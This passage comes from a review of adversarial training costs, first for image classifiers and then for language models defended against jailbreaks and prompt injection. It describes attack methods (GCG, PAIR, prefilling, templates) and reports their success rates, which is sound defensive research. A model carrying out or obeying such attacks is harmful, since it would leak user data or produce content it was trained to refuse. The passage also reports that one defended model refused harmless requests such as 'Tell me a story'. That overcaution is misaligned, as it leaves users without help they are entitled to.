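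An earlier study from the same group, *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining* (Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth, 2024), went further and called adversarial retraining impractical. The researchers attacked support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Their version of retraining adds the attacked examples to the dataset, trains again and repeats the cycle. A support vector machine's training time grows roughly with the square of the number of examples. If the dataset doubles each round, each round takes four times as long as the one before, and the fifth takes about 1,000 times as long as the original training.

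This result does not apply to neural networks. One pass through the data takes a neural network time proportional to the number of images, and standard adversarial training makes new attacked images at each step instead of accumulating old ones. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), makes the broader claim that attackers have a computational advantage because the time they need often grows only linearly. That claim is more plausible for neural networks, since each step of PGD requires computing only one gradient.

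### What a year of updates would cost

When Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, they tolerated longer training because it "can be viewed as a fixed cost". The developer pays once, and the cost is spread over every prediction that the model goes on to make. New attacks make it a recurring cost:

yearly cost = new attacks per year × training runs per attack × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour

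The table assumes four new attacks a year, one full training run for each, and an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hours come from the experiments described earlier, which used different hardware, so the dollar figures are rough.

| Model and training method | GPU-hours per run | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ten-step attack | 6 | $48 |
| ImageNet network, one-step attack, small budget | 49 | $392 |
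| ResNet-152 on ImageNet, 30-step attack, large budget | 6,700 | $53,600 |

Annual retraining costs differ between products mainly because the GPU-hours per run vary by a factor of more than 1,000. Raising the price per GPU-hour from $1 to $10 increases the annual cost only tenfold, and going from one new attack a year to twelve increases it twelvefold.

The other factors matter more for a company that has already chosen its model and training attack. Trying all 120 of Mendes's combinations for every new attack would raise the last figure to $6.4 million, although a sensible developer would do most of that search on a smaller network.

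If the model has to train on the worst of all known attacks for each image, each new attack also makes every later run slower and more expensive. Suppose the ResNet-152 starts with one 30-step attack and has to cover another at each update. By the K + 1 rule, four new attacks in a year would cost about $183,000, compared with $53,600 if each run trained on only one attack. Twelve would cost about $1.2 million, more than six times as much as four. Picking one known attack at random for each batch, as Dai and colleagues did, keeps the cost of each run from rising with the number of attacks.

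For small models, engineers' time costs more than computation. If each update takes an engineer two weeks at $4,000 a week, four updates a year add $32,000 in labour. That is more than 80 times the computing bill in the second row, and it does not include approval or delivery.

The importance of retraining costs also depends on how heavily people use the model. One run of 6,700 GPU-hours costs $13,400. For a service that classifies a million images a day for three years, that is about a thousandth of a cent per image, and monthly retraining would raise it to about 0.04 cents. For a specialist product that handles a thousand images a day over the same period, the cost would be 1.2 cents per image for a single run and 44 cents with monthly retraining. Papernot and colleagues' view therefore holds for a model that stays in service for a long time without a new attack. For a very busy service,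 training remains a small expense even when it is repeated.

Companies that already retrain regularly have a further advantage because they have the data, tests and delivery system they need. Ordinary training of the same ResNet-152 takes about 210 GPU-hours, so four routine updates a year would cost about $1,700. Adversarial training would add about $52,000, which a large malware or fraud-detection company could easily afford. Mendes concludes that the high cost of adversarial training hinders its adoption by industry, but did not survey any companies. In Mendes's MNIST experiments, PGD training took only about nine minutes, 7.5 times as long as ordinary training.

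### Do most companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models at all, so the question of how to retrain them would not arise. Their cost model resembles the earlier break-even calculation, except that they assume a robust model does equally well with and without an attack. If A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, then the robust model avoids

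A · p − z

errors per prediction. With 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, it comes out ahead only if its own accuracy is above 94.05%.

The robust model must also avoid enough errors to justify the cost of training. If it gives up half a percentage point of accuracy and makes a million predictions a year, it avoids a net 0.0095 − 0.005 = 0.0045 errors per prediction, or 4,500 a year. At a retraining cost of $53,600 a year, each avoided error has to be worth at least $12. If the robust model instead gives up 1.7 points, it makes more errors than the ordinary one and would not be worthwhile even if retraining were free.

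Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model can be worthwhile when attacks do much more damage than ordinary mistakes, and give the example of a loan. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may order them to, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

They overstate the cost of training, however. They estimate that a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The experiments described earlier mostly found 8 to 20 times as much, and at most 37. If an ordinary model costs $100,000 to train, a robust one would cost $800,000 at 8 times the computation and $10 million at 100 times. This weakens their argument for companies with large training budgets, but the loss of accuracy would still deter many others.

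Raff and colleagues also argue that attacks are less likely than the research suggests. They consider white-box attacks impractical against most companies, because an attacker who can steal the model can probably do more damage in easier ways. They cite a study in which attackers with incomplete knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. But Papernot, Jha and colleagues fooled hosted models far more often than that with their substitute-network attack, so an attacker's limited knowledge doesn't reliably protect a model.

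They then examined eight reported attacks outside the laboratory and found that robust models would have helped mainly when somebody had already stolen the data or the model, or when customers had a copy of the model, as with Cylance. In other cases, changing the surrounding system would have been better. For example, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government facial-recognition system and took $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign their invoices with a cryptographic key.

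Some of their other suggestions are cheap enough to try before any retraining. A company can require users to sign up with a credit card, which makes repeated probing riskier for an attacker. It can also have experts check a random sample of predictions to estimate how often attacks occur. If they find no attacks in 1,000 predictions, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of inputs. That is far below the 2.2% at which the CIFAR-10 record holder breaks even when all errors cost the same.

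Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products. They also expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive as ordinary security improves, and advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

The surveys they cite suggest that few companies had started. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 found that most practitioners knew little about adversarial attacks. These surveys predate the recent growth in the use of AI, so the figures may be out of date. Still, they suggest that the cost of retraining was not what stopped many companies, because they had not got that far.

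Ordinary retraining may itself give some protection. Raff and colleagues suggest that replacing a model every quarter limits how long an attack stays useful, because one tuned to the old model may not work on the new one. The benefit is limited, though, because attacks can transfer between similar models, and successive versions of a product usually have a lot in common.

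## Can a trained model be hardened without starting again?

A company can make an accurate but undefended model more robust by briefly fine-tuning all its weights on attacked images, or by changing only a small share of the weights. It can also leave the model as it is and clean each image before classifying it.

### Ten epochs instead of a full run

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) fine-tuned ordinary networks for ten epochs on PGD images. The learning rate starts low so that the network keeps what it has learned from clean images. The rate rises over the first few epochs, then falls quickly to limit robust overfitting. The table compares this method with full adversarial training on a 20-step PGD test.

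| Dataset (ℓ∞ budget) | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | Full | 87.3% | 45.8% | 90 hours |
| | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | Full | 62% | 20.5% | 83 hours |
| | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 8 hours |
| ImageNet (2/255) | Full | 68.0% | 45.0% | 280 hours |
| | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

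The fine-tuning times appear to exclude the initial ordinary training, which took about 13 hours for the CIFAR networks. Excluding it is reasonable for a model already in service.

Fine-tuning took about a tenth of the time, but its lead in robustness on the CIFAR datasets is less convincing. The two CIFAR-10 results come from slightly different networks, and robust overfitting probably weakened the fully trained ones. Rice and colleagues stopped standard adversarial training when robust accuracy peaked, and reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, about five points above the fine-tuned network. Jeddi and colleagues also did not test their networks with AutoAttack.

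The result depends on the quality of the starting model. An ImageNet network whose ordinary training included about a billion extra images reached 74.5% clean accuracy and 50.5% accuracy under PGD after the same 32 hours of fine-tuning. A company could therefore keep much of the benefit of a large dataset without generating adversarial examples for all of it.

Fine-tuning also worked on a small industrial problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) studies a network that helps align devices that steer stray particles in an accelerator. Fine-tuning raised the network's robust accuracy by 4.7 to 18.6 points, depending on the budget, and its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. It also outperformed full adversarial training, although the paper gives no figures for that comparison.

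Starting adversarial training from an ordinary model saves time because ordinary epochs take much less computation than adversarial ones. *Ignition Phase* (2025) measured 19 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 124 seconds for an adversarial one with a 20-step attack. Replacing the first 10 to 30 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones saved 8% to 25% of the training time.

As in training from scratch, the attack has to run again at every step of fine-tuning. Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 50,000 CIFAR-10 images once and added the results to the training set. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The retrained network correctly classified 90.1% of previously attacked test images, but running DeepFool again on the new weights fooled it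 99% of the time. DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so it would often fool a robust network too, and the size of the change it needed would be a better measure of robustness. Retraining did help against an attack that adds the same pattern to every image, lowering its success rate from 82% to 13%.

### When the model also has to learn a new task

Many companies start from a public model and fine-tune it for their own task. Adding attacks at this stage can prevent the model from learning the task. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned six undefended models on five datasets. With an attack budget of 4/255 from the first epoch, a Swin transformer trained to identify aircraft types reached only 7.7% clean accuracy.

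The attacks delay learning. Without them, accuracy on the new task rises from the first epoch. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, it did not begin to rise until about epoch 10 on a dataset of varied objects, epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start with clean images and gradually raise the budget to its target. This brought the aircraft model to 73.8% clean accuracy and 32.0% under attack. The method sometimes reduces robustness slightly. On dog breeds, it raised the same network's clean accuracy from 61.9% to 72.7% but lowered its accuracy under attack from 26.9% to 24.3%.

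### Attacking only part of the data

Another way to save time is to attack only the images that are easiest to misclassify. Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, look for these images by making random changes, which need no gradients. They shift each pixel by up to 60 levels or draw a few lines across the image, and select the image if the network's answer changes. This selects about 30% to 40% of the training data. Every third training step uses attacked versions of the selected images, and the other steps are ordinary training. They repeat the selection every four epochs because the network changes.

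On CIFAR-10, training time fell from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, and reported robust accuracy fell from 86.1% to 85.5%. On ImageNet, training time fell by only 17%, from 64.1 to 53.5 hours, because the baseline was free adversarial training, which already takes little extra computation.

The robustness figures are doubtful. Gupta and Narayan do not name the attack they used for testing, and 86% is far above the 49.5% that Song and colleagues measured under PGD for one-step training with the same budget of 4/255. A weak test could hide gradient masking. Gupta and Narayan also trained new networks, so they did not show that the selection works for fine-tuning an existing one.

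### Changing few weights

Training every weight takes memory as well as time, because the computer has to store a gradient for each weight and usually a running average of past gradients. LoRA, a method best known from language models, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added beside them. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) train a small selection of the original weights instead:

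1. Run adversarial training for one epoch and add up the size of each weight's gradient.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the network's main matrices.
3. Restore the original model and continue adversarial training, changing only the selected weights.

In the vision transformer ViT-B, the top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. Zeroing these weights in an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under PGD attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, whereas zeroing a random 5% lowered it to 39.5%.

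The table shows the results for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

| Weights trained | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Time for 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 6.55 GiB | 4.9 hours |
| LoRA, 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 6.13 GiB | 7.1 hours |
| Sparse selection, 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 5.58 GiB | 4.8 hours |

Sparse fine-tuning used 15% less memory but saved almost no time, because each attack step still runs forwards and backwards through the whole network to compute gradients for the pixels. By the earlier estimate for a ten-step attack, computing gradients for the weights takes only about 4% of the computation. Sparse fine-tuning does not save even that, because it computes all the weight gradients and then discards most of them. LoRA probably took longer because its extra matrices are used in every pass, including the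 attack's.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) measured the same effect on a Swin transformer. With a seven-step attack, fine-tuning all the weights took 13.5 hours and fine-tuning only the last layer took 12.0. Without attacks, the times were 2.3 and 0.7 hours. Switching to a one-step attack made fine-tuning about four times faster.

The model was already robust before fine-tuning, which makes it easier to get good results by changing few weights. Training only the last layer with one-step attacks gave 86.7% clean accuracy and 52.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 77.9% and 50.1% for training every weight. An undefended model has no robust features for a new last layer to use.

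Whether the sparse method matches full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also depends on the training loss. With MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, full fine-tuning reached 44.7% under AutoAttack and the sparse method reached 40.5%. All these figures are low for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 with about an eighth as many weights reached 49.2% after full training with TRADES.

Sparse fine-tuning could still make updates easier to deliver. At four bytes per weight, a complete copy of ViT-B takes about 341 megabytes. The 3.1 million changed weights take about 12 megabytes, or about 25 with a list of their positions included.

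To save time as well, the attack has to skip part of the network. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, attack the averages and spreads of the values halfway through a network and fine-tune only the later layers, so neither the attack nor the update needs a backward pass through the first half. This raised the accuracy of ImageNet-trained networks from 24.1% to 27.9% on sketches and from 7.4% to 11.9% on images repainted in other styles. However, the method is meant for changes in style, lighting and image quality, and does not train the network against changes to pixels.

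### Replacing only the image encoder

Some large models contain a part that a developer can harden separately. Vision-language models such as LLaVA answer questions about images. An image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a language model then processes together with the question. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Attacks on the image have to pass through this encoder, which contains only a small part of LLaVA's roughly seven billion weights.

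*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to harden CLIP's image encoder. One of them, an earlier method called TeCoA, trains the encoder on attacked ImageNet images so that each embedding points in the same direction as the text embedding of the correct class, such as "a photo of a cat". This can distort the embeddings of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It can also change an embedding's length, which doesn't affect TeCoA's loss but does affect LLaVA's language model.

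Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. For each image x, it minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one and z is the attacked image. The new encoder thus learns to give an attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image. Because clean embeddings also stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. Fine-tuning took two epochs on ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

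The table gives results for LLaVA with encoders trained at a budget of 4/255. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked (4/255) | Question answering, clean | Question answering, attacked (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
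| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The two encoders in the table did better when the attacker wanted LLaVA to produce an exact sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder and never with the other two. LLaVA's answers with those two did not contain the attacker's text, but they may still have been wrong.

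Hardening also made the encoder less accurate on clean images from datasets that it had not been fine-tuned on. Across 13 such datasets, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 61.1% with FARE and to 54.2% with TeCoA. On satellite photographs, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE.

Newer encoders have improved on these results only a little. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a loss term that matches attacked images to full captions. They trained all the methods on the same images and tested LLaVA on four question-answering datasets under attack at 4/255. Average accuracy was 24.5% with their encoder, 23.6% with FARE and 21.3% with TeCoA.

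Keeping the new embeddings close to CLIP's may limit robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, dropped this requirement. They took encoders adversarially trained on large collections of images and text, then retrained LLaVA around them. Compared with replacement encoders, this raised caption scores under attack by 28 points on average and question-answering accuracy by 11.7 points. However, it loses the main advantage of replacement encoders, which work without changing the rest of the model. Adversarially training LLaVA with its ordinary encoder worsened results on both clean and attacked inputs, so the encoder has to be robust first.

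### Cleaning or randomising the input

A company that cannot change its model can still alter images before they reach it. The simplest way is to transform each image at random, for example by cropping or blurring it, to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Malik and colleagues found that strong random transformations raised an undefended LLaVA's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models. The attacker in their test knew the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. An attacker who did could account for the transformations by averaging the gradient over many of them, as Athalye and colleagues did.

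Denoised smoothing turns randomness into a proof. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, removes the noise with a separate network (the denoiser), classifies the cleaned copies and takes a vote. The denoiser is necessary because an ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the winning answer, no change with an ℓ2 length below

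σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Proving robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 then requires Φ⁻¹(p) = 2, or p = 97.7%. The system cannot try every noisy copy, so it estimates p from a sample. If about 300 copies all get the same answer, p is at least 97.7% with 99.9% confidence. Each prediction therefore takes about 300 passes through both the denoiser and the classifier.

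This guarantee holds even against adaptive attacks, but only within a short proven distance. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and covering every such change at the same noise level would take about four trillion copies. More noise would reduce that number but make the image harder to classify.

Diffusion purification cleans an image before it reaches the classifier by adding enough noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then removing the noise with a diffusion model. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases details that the classifier needs. If cleaning takes 100 steps, each prediction requires 100 passes through the diffusion model.

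Purification has no proof of robustness, so the evidence for it comes from testing, which takes a lot of computation. A 20-step attack that averages 20 random runs at each step, through 100 cleaning steps, needs 40,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model for a single image. Testers may use fewer runs or an approximate gradient to save time, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Adaptive attacks that follow the gradient through the whole cleaning process have reduced robust accuracy well below the figures first reported for this kind of defence.

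The table compares the costs and protection of these methods.

| Method | Training cost | Extra cost per prediction | Original data | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-epoch fine-tuning | About a tenth of full adversarial training | None | Labelled images | Tested against PGD within the training budget |
| Sparse fine-tuning | As long per epoch as fine-tuning every weight, with 15% less memory | None | Labelled images | Tested with AutoAttack within the training budget |
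| Replacement encoder (FARE) | 0.2% of CLIP's training, or none with a public encoder | None | Unlabelled images, or none with a public encoder | Tested against small changes to the image, not to the text |
| Random transformations | None | Very small | None | Tested only against attackers who do not know about them |
| Denoised smoothing | A denoiser, unless a public one suits the images | Hundreds of passes or more | None for the classifier; similar images for the denoiser | Proven with high confidence for small ℓ2 changes |
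| Diffusion purification | A diffusion model, unless a public one suits the images | Often dozens of passes or more | None for the classifier; similar images for the diffusion model | Unproven, and weaker under adaptive attacks |

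## Does adversarial training work for language models?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and writes its reply one token at a time. Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model not to give. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email, to make the model leak private data or do something else the user didn't ask for. Adversarial training has made models more resistant to both, but the trained models still fail against some attacks.

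### What changes when the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but has to change text by replacing whole tokens or adding new ones, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) consider that searching for attacks among so many combinations takes too much computation to do during training, especially on large datasets.

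Text also has no obvious perturbation budget, because adding one "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a paragraph of nonsense may leave a request unchanged. Researchers therefore tend to limit where and how much text the attacker may add, but real attackers can ignore those limits.

Finally, an image has one correct label, but a request can have many harmful replies. Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. For training, developers pair each harmful request with a refusal and with a harmful reply that the attack tries to produce. The loss that Xhonneux and colleagues use is

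−log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful reply | attacked request) − log P(good reply | harmless request)

The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful, since a model that refused everything would do well on the other two.

### R2D2: searching for attack text

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, introduced a method called R2D2, which trains on real attack text. It uses GCG, a white-box attack that follows gradients to find tokens to add to a request. One GCG attack on a model with seven billion weights took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, so R2D2 keeps its attacks and improves them gradually:

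1. Start with a pool of 180 attacked requests, each with a harmful reply as its target.
2. Pick eight at random and improve each one with five GCG steps against the current weights.
3. Update the weights to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 500 updates, and reset a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep the attacks varied.

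Running a full attack for each of the 4,000 examples would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas R2D2's whole training run took 128. ATTA similarly saves computation on images by storing perturbations between epochs.

GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with about 31% against two versions of Llama 2, the most robust of the other models. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. On a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable model without R2D2 scored 6.5.

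The conversation test did not measure a larger loss of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused even "Tell me a story". Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse commands. It accepted some harmful requests worded differently. This problem does not show up on several standard benchmarks because they omit the formatting that marks a message as part of a conversation, and the model refused much less without it.

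### Continuous adversarial training: perturbing embeddings

Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, whose numbers can change by small amounts. Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, attacks these numbers, which makes PGD usable again:

1. Convert a harmful request into embeddings.
2. Run ten PGD steps to make the harmful reply more likely, keeping the change to each embedding below a set length. Xhonneux and colleagues used 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding.
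3. Update the model with the three-part loss above, using LoRA.

Most of the perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any token, so an attacker could not type them. CAT is therefore useful only if its protection carries over to real text, and in these experiments it largely did. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against a CAT model, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. A variant called CAPO replaces the harmless conversations with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. GCG, PAIR and a third method all failed on every request against one small model trained this way, but the test used only 40 requests, so the true success rate of each attack could be as high as about 7%.

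Fine-tuning in the same way without the attacks gave no protection. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from only four models.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why training on perturbed embeddings helps protect against attacks made of real tokens. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some real attack text to CAT and takes about as long to run. The same paper cites evidence that training on short attack suffixes can protect against much longer ones, and that the protected length grows as the square of the training length.

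### Latent adversarial training: perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, attacks the model further in, at the activations that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because the later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do. Their version works as follows:

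1. Run a harmful request through the model and record the activations at four layers spread through the network.
2. Use PGD to change those activations so that the harmful reply becomes more likely. Each layer has its own ℓ2 budget, and only the positions of the request's tokens may change.
3. With the changes in place, update the weights to favour the refusal over the harmful reply.
4. Also train on harmless conversations, or penalise changes in the model's answers to them.

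Earlier versions of latent adversarial training (LAT) pushed the model away from the correct answer instead of towards a particular harmful one. They did about as well as the later version under some attacks and much worse under others.

The table shows the success rates of three attacks on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply.

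| Training | MMLU score | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 63.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbed embeddings and activations | 61.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Refusal training alone appeared to make the model weaker against PAIR, and adding the perturbations reversed this. The last row combines CAT and LAT, so LAT's own contribution is unclear. The success rates may also be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that most of the successes their automated judge counted were false alarms in some cases. They still found ways to jailbreak the trained model by hand.

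### What the three methods cost

Published comparisons of the compute these methods use give very different ratios. Xhonneux and colleagues count 299 times as many forward and backward passes for R2D2 as for CAPO, but they assume 2,000 weight updates for R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Sheshadri and colleagues count over 700 times as many passes for R2D2 as for their own method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. These last two ratios differ partly because counting passes doesn't account for how many of them a processor can run in parallel.

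He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate FLOPs instead. They count 2 × N × T FLOPs for a forward pass, where N is the number of weights and T the number of tokens. An attack step takes two-thirds as much computation as an ordinary weight update, as in the earlier estimate for images. Eight attack steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in LAT.

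They also propose a cheaper form of LAT with two changes. The first leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to the activations at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the vector of activations for one token, and R picks out a few directions in activation space. The correction replaces the part of h along those directions with a learned value, Wh + b, and leaves the rest unchanged. The second change computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model, which omits the 25% of internal units that matter least to the loss.

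The table compares the methods on models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. It lists the compute per training step, in trillions of FLOPs, followed by GCG's success rate.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – / 97% | – / 99% | – / 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
| CAT | 185 / 8% | 76 / 35% | 32 / 19% |
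| LAT | 167 / 2% | 66 / 10% | 29 / 14% |
| Low-rank LAT | 140 / 15% | 39 / 26% | 20 / 33% |

R2D2 takes 22 times as much compute as LAT on the largest model but only five or six times as much on the others. These ratios are far below 299 partly because He and colleagues use a version of R2D2 that prepares its attacks in advance and reuses them. CAT takes a little more compute than LAT because its attack has to compute gradients all the way back to the embeddings.

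The low-rank method needs 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT on average. It kept most of the protection against GCG but was weaker than LAT on all three models. On Qwen, suffixes of random tokens succeeded 38% of the time with the low-rank method and 6% with LAT. The smaller copy also has to stay close to the original. Removing 25% of the units from the Pythia copy raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing 50% raised it to 89%.

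The low-rank method saves most on memory and delivery. In two tests, it used 57% and 74% less peak memory than LAT, and each step took 32% and 13% less time. The number of weights it trains is at most 0.02% of the number in the model. For the Llama model, an update would contain about 530,000 numbers, or roughly one megabyte, while a full copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes. He et al. tested the method only on classifiers, so nobody yet knows how well it protects a model that writes free text.

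### Do bigger models and more training keep pace with attackers?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues studied models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Size alone was not a reliable defence. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

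Adversarial training worked at every model size. Each round added 200 new attacks to a pool and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation because each round required more.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. Their results roughly follow

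attack computation ∝ (training computation)ˢ

with s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training would force the attacker to spend only 1.4 times as much. When both sides double their computation, the attacker gains.

This compares growth rates, not total compute, and an attacker using GCG in this way must repeat the computation for every input. Larger models also started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. They trained with GCG, and methods that need less compute, such as LAT, might give defenders more robustness for the same amount of compute.

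Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack not used in training. The larger models kept most of their protection when the attack text was moved slightly away from the end of the message, but no model was reliably protected when the text came at the beginning.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness by the average number of FLOPs an attacker uses before half of the attacks succeed. For GCG, the average rose from 20 trillion on a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 400 trillion on one with 7 billion. But the larger model has about 15 times as many weights, and GCG runs the model at every step, so most of the 20-fold rise comes from each step taking more compute. Against ready-made jailbreak templates, which need no search, the average rose only from 8 trillion to 23 trillion.

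These are small obstacles. The GCG experiments took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for 200 requests, or about one to three GPU-minutes per request. At $2 per GPU-hour, each request would cost 3 to 10 cents.

Later training can also undo robustness. The table shows how often attacks succeeded within ten steps at four training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, and for a Qwen 3 model before and after reinforcement learning for safety.

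| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example replies | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferred replies | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion weights | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| The same model after safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages removed much of that robustness. Developers who retrain a model to improve its other skills should therefore repeat the security tests. Safety training on Qwen 3 with attacks written in natural language helped against PAIR but made the model more vulnerable to GCG's strings of tokens. Similarly, training a network on one kind of image attack can weaken it against another.

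Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test with adaptive attacks, so their figures probably overstate robustness. They cite earlier tests in which attacks adapted to 12 published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers reported success rates near zero.

### What developers do with models in service

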